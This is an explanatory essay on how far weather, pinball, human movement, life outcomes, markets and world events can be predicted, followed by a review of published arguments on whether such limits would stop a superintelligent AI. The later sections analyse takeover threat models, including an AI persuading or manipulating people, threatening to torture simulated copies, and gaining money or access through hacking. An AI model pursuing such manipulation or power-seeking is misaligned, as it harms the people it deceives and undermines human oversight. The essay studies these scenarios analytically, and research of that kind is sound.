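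At 3.6 bits per parameter, Talkie could memorise about 47 billion bits, or six gigabytes. If its 260 billion training tokens carry three bits each, they contain 780 billion bits, so it could memorise at most about 6% of that text word for word. To predict the rest, it has to rely on patterns. Morris and colleagues saw that models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to depend more on what passages had in common.

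These figures apply to what a model stores in its parameters. An agent that can save files and search them later can store far more. A billion lock settings would fit on a cheap memory card.

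## Measured predictability of weather, people, markets and world events

An agent that knows a system's rules and has plenty of computing power may still fail to predict it, because no instrument measures the starting state exactly. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because errors in the measured orbits grow slowly. In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially, so the prediction horizon can be short even with excellent instruments. Researchers have estimated this horizon for the weather and similar limits for human behaviour. Many of these estimates depend heavily on what data the forecaster had and exactly what the forecaster was trying to predict, though people often quote them as facts about the world.

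### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger (2023) calculated how far ahead anyone could predict a simplified game of pinball. Three disks of radius R stand in a triangle, at least a distance L apart. A ball moves between them at constant speed and bounces off each disk as light bounces off a mirror. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

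Suppose the ball is heading for a point a distance b to one side of a disk's centre. It strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and its new path makes an angle of 2θ with its old one. If b is uncertain by a small amount db, then θ is uncertain by dθ = db/(R cos θ), and the new direction is uncertain by 2dθ. By the time the ball has travelled a distance L to the next disk, the error in its position is at least

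2L dθ = 2L db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db

With disks of radius 2 centimetres placed 5 centimetres apart, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is more than a disk's radius. The forecaster can then no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

Each bounce multiplies the error by five, which destroys log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information about the ball's position. Twelve bounces destroy about 28 bits. Predicting one more bounce requires another 2.3 bits in the first measurement, which means an instrument five times as precise.

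| Error in the first measurement | Bounces until the error exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | 4 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 7 |
| A millionth of a millimetre | 11 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |

Making the measurement a million times more precise, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, extends the prediction by only eight bounces. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes this as a logarithmic return on better measurement.

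Quantum mechanics allows something as heavy as a pinball to be placed far more precisely than an atom's width, the limit Heninger gives. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how small the errors in position and momentum can be together. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the best compromise is a position error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, less than a ten-millionth of an atom's width. That error would take about 22 bounces to grow to the size of a disk, although the jiggling of atoms on the ball and disks would probably spoil the forecast sooner. The correction barely changes the conclusion, because ten million times the precision adds only about ten bounces.

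As with the Lorenz equations, a forecaster who can no longer predict the ball's position may still know the odds of finding it in each part of the table. Heninger and Johnson note that in more complicated systems the statistics can also change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

Real pinball also has flippers. According to Heninger, professional players catch the ball, then aim it up ramps where its motion isn't chaotic. Each catch gives the player a fresh observation to start from, so they never need to predict 12 bounces. Feedback gives the same advantage to anyone controlling a chaotic system.

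### Where the two-week weather limit came from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Textbooks often state this limit and usually credit it to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. In an early computer model of the atmosphere, errors doubled every five days, which suggested that forecasts would become useless after about two weeks. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* collects 1960s estimates ranging from two weeks to at least three. It compares the limit to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, because both are extrapolations from experience rather than laws of physics.

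In 1969 Lorenz argued that more accurate measurements can't extend weather forecasts indefinitely, because small features of the atmosphere change faster than large ones. His model gave a horizon of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. Errors in the clouds spread to the storms and then to the largest patterns, so even a perfect map of every storm would not remove the limit. If errors instead simply doubled every five days, each halving of the measurement error would add five days to the forecast.

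Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the argument with a simplified example. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and treat the air in each box as uniform. Suppose such a model can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes removes some errors, but the remaining errors are in smaller features, where they double twice as fast. The improvement therefore adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again, and so on:

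7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Each halving of the error here extends the forecast by half as much as the one before, whereas in pinball every halving adds the same small amount of time. Ten halvings would shrink the boxes to 10 metres and bring the forecast to within ten minutes of the 14-day limit. Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid flow behave this way, and that two weeks is an average, with some states of the atmosphere much more predictable than others. Forecasters estimate how predictable the current state is by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points and seeing how quickly they diverge.

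The best direct estimates come from detailed weather models. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) estimated that the best forecasts are useful for about ten days ahead, up from seven days 30 years earlier. They counted a forecast as useful if its predicted departures from the seasonal average had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual ones. They also ran Europe's leading weather model repeatedly from starting states that differed by only a tenth of the usual measurement error. After 15 days, the forecasts for one winter period differed from each other almost as much as randomly chosen days at that time of year. One forecast predicted slightly warmer weather than normal in northern Europe when it was unusually cold.

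Zhang and colleagues concluded that reducing measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. That would require about 3.3 more bits of accurate information per number in the starting state. Their method compares runs of the same model, so the estimate is reliable only if errors grow in the model as they do in the real atmosphere.

### Weather forecasts corrected with hindsight

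Vonich and Hakim looked for starting states that would have led to good long-range forecasts of the weather that actually occurred. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model that Google DeepMind trained on a reconstruction of global conditions between 1979 and 2015.

They ran a GraphCast forecast from the reconstructed weather at a particular moment in 2020, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the error. They then adjusted the starting state to reduce the error and ran the forecast again. They repeated this for up to 100 rounds for a two-day forecast, then did the same for longer and longer periods.

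They did this for 732 starting times. Correcting the starting states reduced the ten-day error by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of these times, they extended the corrections to 32 days. Those forecasts remained useful, by the 0.6 standard, for 27.5 days, and kept some skill until day 33. The corrections were about as large as ordinary errors in measuring the atmosphere.

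Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to correct the starting states. By the data processing inequality, a real forecast can't contain more information about the future than the observations behind it. The corrected starting states can contain more than those observations, because the corrections add information about the later weather. But a starting state is too small to list the whole answer, and GraphCast still has to generate a 32-day forecast with about 60 times as many numbers.

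Vonich and Hakim argued that such long forecasts would be hard to explain if small errors always ruined large-scale predictions within two weeks. But changing the starting state might also improve a forecast by cancelling out GraphCast's own mistakes. To check, they gave the corrected states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Four days into the forecast, the corrections reduced GraphCast's error by 62% on average and Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of each corrected state, which may explain some of the difference, but many of the corrections evidently compensated for GraphCast's mistakes rather than describing the atmosphere more accurately.

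A later experiment made the original result look weaker. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, kept the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast with a LoRA add-on. Across 36 starting dates, correcting the starting state reduced the error over ten days by 79%, correcting the model by 76%, and correcting both by 80%. A separate model correction for each day reduced it by 87%. Since such different changes work about equally well, a large improvement does not show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

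They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. This raised Pangu-Weather's average improvement from 14% to 21%, while GraphCast's improvement from the starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%. The two models could still share faults. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day forecasts show the atmosphere is predictable that far ahead, because they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from correcting the starting state and how much from fitting it to one particular stretch of weather.

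So neither the two-week limit nor a 30-day limit has been proved. A convincing test would require finding the better starting state before the weather happens. When Vonich and Hakim added the average of all their corrections to every starting state, instead of a separate correction for each date, errors fell by 1% to 2%.

### Forecasting less detail

AI weather models also raise doubts about how far we can infer the atmosphere's limits from a model's behaviour. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models don't reproduce the very fast growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described, and traced this to training data that leave out small, fast features of the atmosphere. A model can learn how those features usually affect large weather patterns without simulating them, and so avoids the errors that simulating them would introduce.

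One test of this explanation used a set of equations with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than one trained on all the variables at every step. In another comparison, a version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward in 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while a version with one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days, although the one-hour version's small errors grew more realistically. The one-hour version also has to reuse its own output 24 times as often, so accumulated mistakes may account for part of the difference.

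Slow error growth in an AI model is therefore weak evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere. However, these models do show that about 40 years of past records can be enough to forecast the weather. One earlier study estimated that forecasting from records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of them, but that estimate applies only to a forecaster that searches for a past state closely matching the present one and copies what happened next. Neural networks instead learn general rules for how weather changes, and can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to another.

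The horizon also depends on how much detail the forecast needs. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) built an AI model that predicts only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere and leaves out details that no one can predict weeks ahead. On several measures, it outperformed the leading European physics-based forecasts at five to six weeks. A farmer deciding what to plant may need to know only whether next month will be drier than usual, which can be forecast without predicting the position of any storm.

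### Where people go

Human behaviour has no agreed equations, so researchers estimate its predictability from records. In the best-known study, *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) concluded that an ideal method could predict people's movements with up to 93% accuracy. They used three months of anonymous mobile-phone records from 50,000 people, chosen at random from 10 million, according to Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010). The records showed which phone mast was nearest each time a person made a call. The final analysis covered 45,000 of these people and divided their time into hours.

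Song and colleagues first estimated the entropy of each person's movements, which is low if the person spends most of their time at home and work, and lower still if the order of visits is regular. They measured this regularity with a method related to file compression, which finds sequences of places that have occurred before and gives a lower entropy estimate when those sequences are longer.

They then used Fano's inequality to turn the entropy left once the forecaster knows the person's past movements into an upper limit on accuracy. For someone who visits 50 places, a remaining entropy of 0.76 bits gives a limit of 93%. Without any record of the person's habits, the entropy could be as high as 5.6 bits, in which case the best guess would be right 2% of the time. People who regularly travelled far were about as predictable as those who stayed near home, according to *Predictability of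 Complex Systems* (2025).

Much of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, analysed location data from 604 people in Copenhagen, most of them students. With one-hour periods and squares 1.7 kilometres wide, similar to those in the phone study, the upper limit on predictability was 95.5%. Guessing that each person would remain in the same square was right 88.3% of the time. A researcher can push the limit arbitrarily close to 100% by making the periods shorter or the squares larger, without learning anything more about the people.

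Ikanovic and Mollgaard therefore tried to predict where people would go next after leaving a place. The upper limit on predictability fell to 71.1%, and a simple method that chose the place each person most often visited after the current one was right 39.8% of the time. People who regularly visited more places were harder to predict, but the distance they travelled made no difference. Extroverts were slightly harder to predict than other people.

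These percentages limit only predictions made from a person's past locations. Someone who also read the person's calendar, messages or train tickets could face a higher limit, because each new source can reduce the remaining entropy. Fano's inequality gives a maximum that may be out of reach, so some or all of the gap between 39.8% and 71.1% may be impossible to close, even with a better method.

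In some data sets, there is little room for better prediction. Lu, Wetter and colleagues, in *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, studied phone records from 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire and calculated a maximum predictability of 88%. Simple models based on recent locations were already right 87% of the time for one class of movements and 95% for another. Even a much more intelligent forecaster could hardly improve on the 87% with the same records.

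### How lives turn out

Life outcomes are much harder to predict than a person's location in the next hour. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families with a 15-year-old child, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether it struggled to pay for necessities. The teams used data from the child's birth to age nine, taken from a survey that had followed 4,242 American families since the birth and recorded nearly 13,000 facts about each. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results in 2020.

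The organisers measured how much of the variation between families each model explained. Guessing the average for everyone scores 0%, and perfect predictions score 100%. The best models scored about 20% for grades and material hardship and about 5% for the other outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model that used four facts about each family. For a quantity that follows a bell curve, explaining 20% of the variation amounts to 0.16 bits of information, and 5% amounts to 0.04 bits.

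The 160 teams used many methods, so poor technique probably does not explain the low scores. Their predictions also resembled each other more than they resembled the real outcomes, which suggests that the teams had found most of the patterns anyone could find in the data. But the data were seriously limited. The teams had only about 2,100 families to train their models on, far fewer than the number of facts about each family. A survey may not record a good teacher or a bad landlord, and one taken when a child was nine could not record an illness or job loss four years later.

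The Challenge therefore gives a limit for that survey and that sample, with a six-year gap between the last data and the outcome. Data on more families would help models find weaker patterns, and new observations at age 14 would reveal some of what had happened since age 9. The results don't show how well an observer with access to school records, bank accounts and daily conversations could predict a child's future.

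### What spreads online

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, studied how well anyone could predict how far a Twitter post would spread. They tried to separate error due to insufficient data or poor models from error due to chance events as people pass the post on. Even with a very large amount of data about users, content and past posts, their best models explained less than half of the variation in spread.

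A simple model shows how much luck can matter. Suppose half of all posts are good and half are dull. Each reader passes a good post on to 0.5 other people on average and a dull one to 0.3, with random variation around those averages. If each post starts with one reader, a forecaster who knows exactly which posts are good can explain only 3% of the variation in their final reach. If each post starts with 1,000 readers, the same knowledge explains 97%, because the random differences between readers mostly cancel out.

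Martin and colleagues ran more realistic simulations on a network resembling Twitter. Forecasts could be highly accurate if posts were very similar and the forecaster knew their quality exactly, but small errors in judging quality reduced accuracy considerably. They concluded that the realistic limit was close to what their models had already achieved, and probably even lower for social systems with less data.

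This is better evidence for a limit in the world than the Fragile Families results, but it depends on what the simulation treats as chance. The simulation draws each reader's decision at random. A forecaster who knew that a celebrity was about to share the post could predict the outcome much better. So could someone able to pay a thousand people to share it, though that person would also be controlling the outcome.

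### Why better traders make prices harder to predict

In financial markets, forecasters change the prices they are forecasting. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $100 if a drug trial succeeds and nothing if it fails, and traders think success has a 60% chance. Ignoring interest and any reward for taking risks, the shares should cost $60. If someone notices a published result that raises the chance to 70%, they can buy shares at $60 that are worth $70 on average. Their buying pushes the price up towards $70.

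The published result is still just as informative about the drug trial, but it no longer helps anyone profit from the shares because the price already reflects it. The next change in price depends on news that traders don't yet have, which could be good or bad. The economist Paul Samuelson proved in 1965 that if today's price equals the expected final value given everything traders know, the expected change from today's price to tomorrow's is zero.

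As traders get better at using information, prices become more accurate and their changes harder to predict. A market can give an excellent estimate of an election's outcome even though nobody can tell whether its price will rise or fall tomorrow. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that prices can't reflect all information if that information is costly to get. If prices did, nobody would pay to research companies, and prices would stop reflecting new facts.

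The difficulty of beating the market thus measures how good the other traders are, and is little evidence of how predictable companies or economies are. An AI system that analysed public documents better than anyone else might make large profits at first because, as in Kelly's betting model, a trader profits from information the price does not yet include. Once competitors used equally good systems, the same analysis would earn almost nothing.

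### Forecasting world events

Researchers compare forecasters of elections, wars and economic events by asking them for probabilities and checking what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the result, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it doesn't.

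In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested a language model that searched the news before answering. On questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, it scored 0.179, worse than the 0.149 for the combined forecasts of the sites' human users. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from its continuing test, ForecastBench. The best language model scored 0.101, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions, scored 0.081. These scores are adjusted for question difficulty, so they aren't comparable with those from 2024. From the rate of improvement, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026.

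The difference between 0.101 and 0.081 is smaller than it may seem. A forecaster who is 89% sure of every answer and right 89% of the time scores about 0.10, while one who is 91% sure and right 91% of the time scores about 0.08. Both results come from models older and weaker than those of 2026, so neither is a good guide to what AI forecasters can do now.

Even the superforecasters' score doesn't measure how predictable the world is. If an event has a 70% chance given everything anyone could observe, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, and no one can do better. But a forecaster who missed an important document could also score 0.21. If a new forecaster does better on the same questions, by more than luck could explain, part of the earlier error must have come from missing information or poor reasoning. Past scores can therefore prove that a certain level of accuracy is possible,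 but not that it is the highest possible.

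## Published arguments that information limits cap AI power, and the replies

Several writers have used limits on prediction to argue that even a very intelligent AI could not outdo people by much. Their critics mostly accept that the limits exist, but the two sides disagree about how close people already are to them and how much an AI could gain by getting closer.

### Headroom above human skill

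AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses the word *headroom* for the difference between human ability at a task and the best ability possible. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because most children learn to force a draw. Pinball has little, according to AI Impacts, because nobody can predict the ball beyond a few bounces. Chess has a great deal. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives 2882 as the highest rating any person has reached and more than 3600 for the best programs. By the rating system's formula, the best human player would score about 1.6 points in 100 games against such a program.

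For decades, experts misjudged how much better than the best humans it was possible to play chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts that Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. Anyone who argues that AI power has a ceiling therefore needs evidence that people are near it, as well as proof that it exists.

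### Can an AI improve itself without limit?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned of an *intelligence explosion*. In this scenario an AI improves itself, uses its greater intelligence to improve itself faster, and soon leaves everyone else behind. Bostrom's model is

dI/dt = O/R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is its resistance to improvement. If O rises in proportion to I while R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

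Benthall pointed out that resistance (R) may rise too, for example because a system finds the easy improvements first. Suppose intelligence (I) starts at 1 and initially grows by one unit a year. If resistance stays constant, intelligence reaches about 22,000 after ten years. If resistance rises linearly with intelligence, so that growth can never exceed two units a year, intelligence reaches only 18 in the same period.

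To find out whether resistance does rise, Benthall examined prediction, a skill that most goals require. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI cannot become much more intelligent without predicting better.
2. It can predict better only by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from a better *prior* (the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing any data) or obtaining better data.
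3. No calculation can be more accurate than a perfect one, none can run faster than the hardware allows, and an agent has no intelligent way to change its own prior.
4. Better data have to come from outside the agent.
5. An AI therefore cannot cause an intelligence explosion by modifying itself alone.

Limits on accuracy and speed put a ceiling on improvement, but explosive growth could still happen before a system reaches it. Suppose a system's ability doubles every month at first, then grows more slowly as it smoothly approaches a ceiling of 1,000 times its starting level. It would reach 500 times its starting level in ten months, compared with nine months if there were no ceiling.

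Present systems seem to be far from both limits. For example, the model trained on planetary orbits missed Newton's law, and a perfect reasoner would have done much better with the same data. AI agents helped set the factoring records of 2026 by rewriting existing software to run faster on GPUs. Hardware is more than 10³⁶ times slower than the physical limit, so a system that can get better hardware has a lot of room to improve.

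The claim about priors is true of an ideal reasoner, which starts with a probability for every possible hypothesis. Real systems have never considered most hypotheses, and can improve their predictions by thinking of new ones. More data can also make up for a poor prior. An agent whose starting odds on the true hypothesis are a thousand times too low needs only about ten extra bits of evidence to correct them.

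The conclusion depends most on the words "by modifying itself alone". An AI with an internet connection can read, run experiments, pay people to take measurements and rent more computers. Benthall lists the difficulty of getting more data as unknown, and says that an intelligence explosion becomes unlikely if data and hardware get harder to find as the system grows. Whether they do would have to be measured, and the paper contains no measurements. Benthall accepts that the argument is not decisive and recommends paying more attention to who controls computing hardware and stored data. This advice is sensible even if an explosion is possible, because an AI that needs more hardware or data has to get it from somewhere.

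### An unpredictable environment

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that the world probably limits how intelligent anything can be. Intelligent decisions depend on forecasts, and errors build up as a forecaster looks further ahead, until extra computing power no longer helps.

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. The main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament organised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues. Its superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. The other participants' methods therefore partly determined how far ahead they could forecast reliably. Sotala's 2016 draft adds that the superforecasters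 beat professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data.

The superforecasters did this without vastly more effort, and some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. Sotala also describes a professor who predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. He considered inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, while less skilled experts considered only the first two and mostly followed their political views. His main mistake was to believe the government's promise to close unproductive factories quickly, which he could have corrected by including the government's caution in his model. People can usually keep track of only about three causes when they imagine how a situation will develop, whereas computer models can include thousands.

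Some subjects may be impossible for anyone to forecast. The draft cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. History would have been very different, but nobody could have said how. Experience also helps less in jobs with little feedback. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, so they become skilled, while intelligence analysts may never find out. An AI would have the same difficulty learning from events whose outcomes it never sees.

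The 2016 draft agrees that no AI could plan world conquest completely in advance. It compares an AI to a strong board game player, who cannot plan the whole game from the first move but responds to each new position better than a weaker opponent. The comparison weakens Lawrence's argument considerably, because an agent that keeps observing and changing its plans can act intelligently without forecasting far ahead.

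The tournament shows that most people, including professionals, were well short of the limit. But it compared only people, so it does not show how far an AI could surpass the superforecasters. For that, the draft uses an argument from biology: the width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the slow speed of nerve signals all restrict human intelligence, and it would be a coincidence if greater intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level they allow.

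Some evidence from very able people supports this. A long American study followed children who scored in the top 1% on ability tests. Of the top quarter of this group, 3% later gained tenure at a leading American university and 7.5% earned patents, compared with 0.4% and 3.8% of the bottom quarter. But university posts are competitive, so a small difference in ability may decide who gets a job without making a large difference to what they discover.

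### Long-range goals and Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI systems may become far better than people at many tasks. They doubt that this would let an AI take control, for the following reasons:

1. An AI with long-term goals of its own would have to defeat people who have powerful AI tools for short-term tasks.
2. In a complicated world, forecasts get worse the further ahead they look, until sophisticated methods do no better than rules of thumb.
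3. Greater intelligence is therefore less of an advantage in long-range strategy than in short-term work such as engineering.
4. An AI with long-term goals would therefore have no overwhelming advantage over people with AI tools.

Barak and Edelman compare two ways a company might use AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and managers could check whether the share rose. An AI chief executive might instead follow a plan that nobody could explain briefly, as a chess program may sacrifice its queen based on thousands of possible continuations. They think the real world is too unpredictable for the second kind of plan to be worth much.

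Their evidence includes the scores that Swedish men in various occupations had earned on the army's entrance tests. The average man scores about 5.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
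| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Leaders generally earn more than professionals but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman write that if processing information were the key to leadership, we would expect leaders to come from the top thousandth of the population on these tests.

AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb for an unpredictable world is difficult. In its view, the marginal benefit of intelligence, or the improvement from a little more of it, is lower in such a world. The Swedish scores could also reflect companies trading some intelligence for charisma when they choose leaders.

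A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose success as a leader depends equally on 16 unrelated traits, including intelligence, and companies choose the best person in every thousand. These leaders will average about 0.84 standard deviations above the population in intelligence, almost the same as the 0.85 for the heads of large Swedish firms, even though extra intelligence never becomes less useful in this model. The model also partly supports Barak and Edelman, because an AI that was average in the other 15 traits would need to be more than 13 standard deviations above average in intelligence to match those leaders.

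The Swedish figures also count against Barak and Edelman's argument. Among chief executives, the average score rises with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7. Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as longer-range, so by their definition the chief executives with the longest-range jobs score highest on average. The averages all lie between 0.4 and 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

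The weakest step in the argument is the inference that if an AI's advantage is smaller, it won't be overwhelming. AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligent AI, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy.

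An AI may not need a long-range strategy either. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and marketing, which can all bring in money or access within weeks. An agent could pursue a distant goal through a series of such gains, making a new plan after each one. Barak and Edelman reply that people's own AI tools will also be good at these tasks, and could help prove that important software is secure. They may be right, but this reply depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers, not on how far ahead anyone can predict.

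Barak and Edelman argue that long tasks are hard to learn through reinforcement learning. If every step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. On the longer task, it would hardly ever receive a reward to learn from. But if the chance of a dead end falls to 0.1% per step, the agent completes the 1,000-step task 37% of the time. The problem therefore shrinks as agents become more reliable, and developers can also reduce it by rewarding partial progress.

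### Simulating and persuading particular people

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos puts a low ceiling on some skills, however intelligent the agent. AI Impacts applies this to a kind of story sometimes told about superintelligent AI, in which an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a chain of events that ends with the AI in control of deadly factories. AI Impacts objects that no agent could plan this, because the chain passes through too many chaotic systems. The objection is sound for any plan that depends on a long series of exact predictions with no chance to correct them.

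AI Impacts also makes a more ambitious argument, that chaos in the brain may limit an AI's ability to persuade people. Neurons can behave chaotically, and small differences between two chaotic groups of neurons typically grow large in less than a second, so even the best possible copy of a person's brain would soon stop matching the original. An AI therefore could not try thousands of sentences on a simulated person and choose the one certain to work on the real one. It would have to rely on general rules about how people behave, as human persuaders do. AI Impacts thinks it plausible that this skill has a fairly low ceiling.

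The first part of this argument is stronger than the last. After a second, every neuron may fire differently in two copies of a brain, but both copies will still refuse to sell their house for a dollar. AI Impacts acknowledges that much behaviour is predictable, because some of the brain is not chaotic and because chaotic activity can have stable averages. If so, an AI could run an imperfect simulation many times and estimate how often each sentence would have the intended effect. AI Impacts replies that the averages may themselves change unpredictably, but does not claim to know whether they do. It suggests studying how well people have managed to brainwash each other, but had not yet carried out that check.

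A persuader in a real conversation can also adjust to the listener's reactions. Often it doesn't matter which listener agrees. If one person in a hundred would grant a request, an AI that asks 1,000 people will almost certainly find at least one. But if its plan requires ten particular people to agree, and each does so half the time, the plan succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. People's unpredictability is therefore a serious obstacle to plans that depend on several particular people, but it hardly affects plans that need only one person out of many to agree.

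AI Impacts also doubts a superintelligent AI's hypothetical threat to create many simulated copies of a person and torture the copies unless the person obeys. The person might give in for fear of being one of the copies. Chaos would make each copy's later behaviour differ from the original's, but the threat could still work. Its success depends on whether the person could tell that they were not a copy, and a copy could feel just like the original.

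### An argument that proves too much

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that arguments from chaos would also rule out human achievements. In simplified form, the argument is that plans require prediction, chaotic systems are common and nobody can predict them, so no superintelligence could achieve much by planning. The same argument applies equally well to human beings, but its conclusion is false for them, since people have built dams, eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon.

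A defender of the argument could claim that people have already found nearly all the regular, predictable parts of the world, which leaves only chaos for an AI to explore. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that this is very hard to show. Human science is still advancing, so the defender must allow for a lot of further progress, and must also rule out every way of avoiding a chaotic system or making it predictable. Skilled pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the table, and a player who cared only about the score could use a magnet to control the ball. Rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, steadily upright.

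This reply rebuts the general argument, but Heninger and Johnson make a narrower one. They say that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room for improvement, and they claim low ceilings only for particular predictions. To refute that, a critic would have to examine each prediction and ask whether an agent needs it. The reply also includes the claim that the limits from chaos would not stop a superintelligence from taking over. The evidence given is that nobody has shown how little regularity remains to be found, but little may remain.

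### Irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most specific of these arguments in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they argue that many areas have a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events themselves, and that people already perform close to that limit. They expect AI to far outperform people in relatively few real-world tasks, mainly those like chess where speed matters.

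Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They are unsure how to count small human weaknesses, such as overconfidence in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

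Nobody doubts that some error is irreducible, but the argument depends on the claim that trained people are already near the limit, and the essay offers no measurement to support it. Intelligence analysts with classified data might have seemed close to the limit until the superforecasters beat them. *AI is not normal technology* gives the further example of predicting protein shapes, where people levelled off at about 40% accuracy and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Speed was not the main obstacle there, so the example counts against the view that people fall behind mainly where speed matters. It is weaker evidence about elections, because a protein's shape follows largely from its chemistry, while an election can depend on events that have not happened yet.

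Narayanan and Kapoor also say that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. *AI is not normal technology* objects that this is true by definition, because any improvement in the AI also improves the team. Teams of people and chess programs beat programs alone for some years, but by about 2013, according to the essay, the human partner had become useless. Comparing AI with human-AI teams is therefore informative only if the human adds something.

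### Forecasting after 2025

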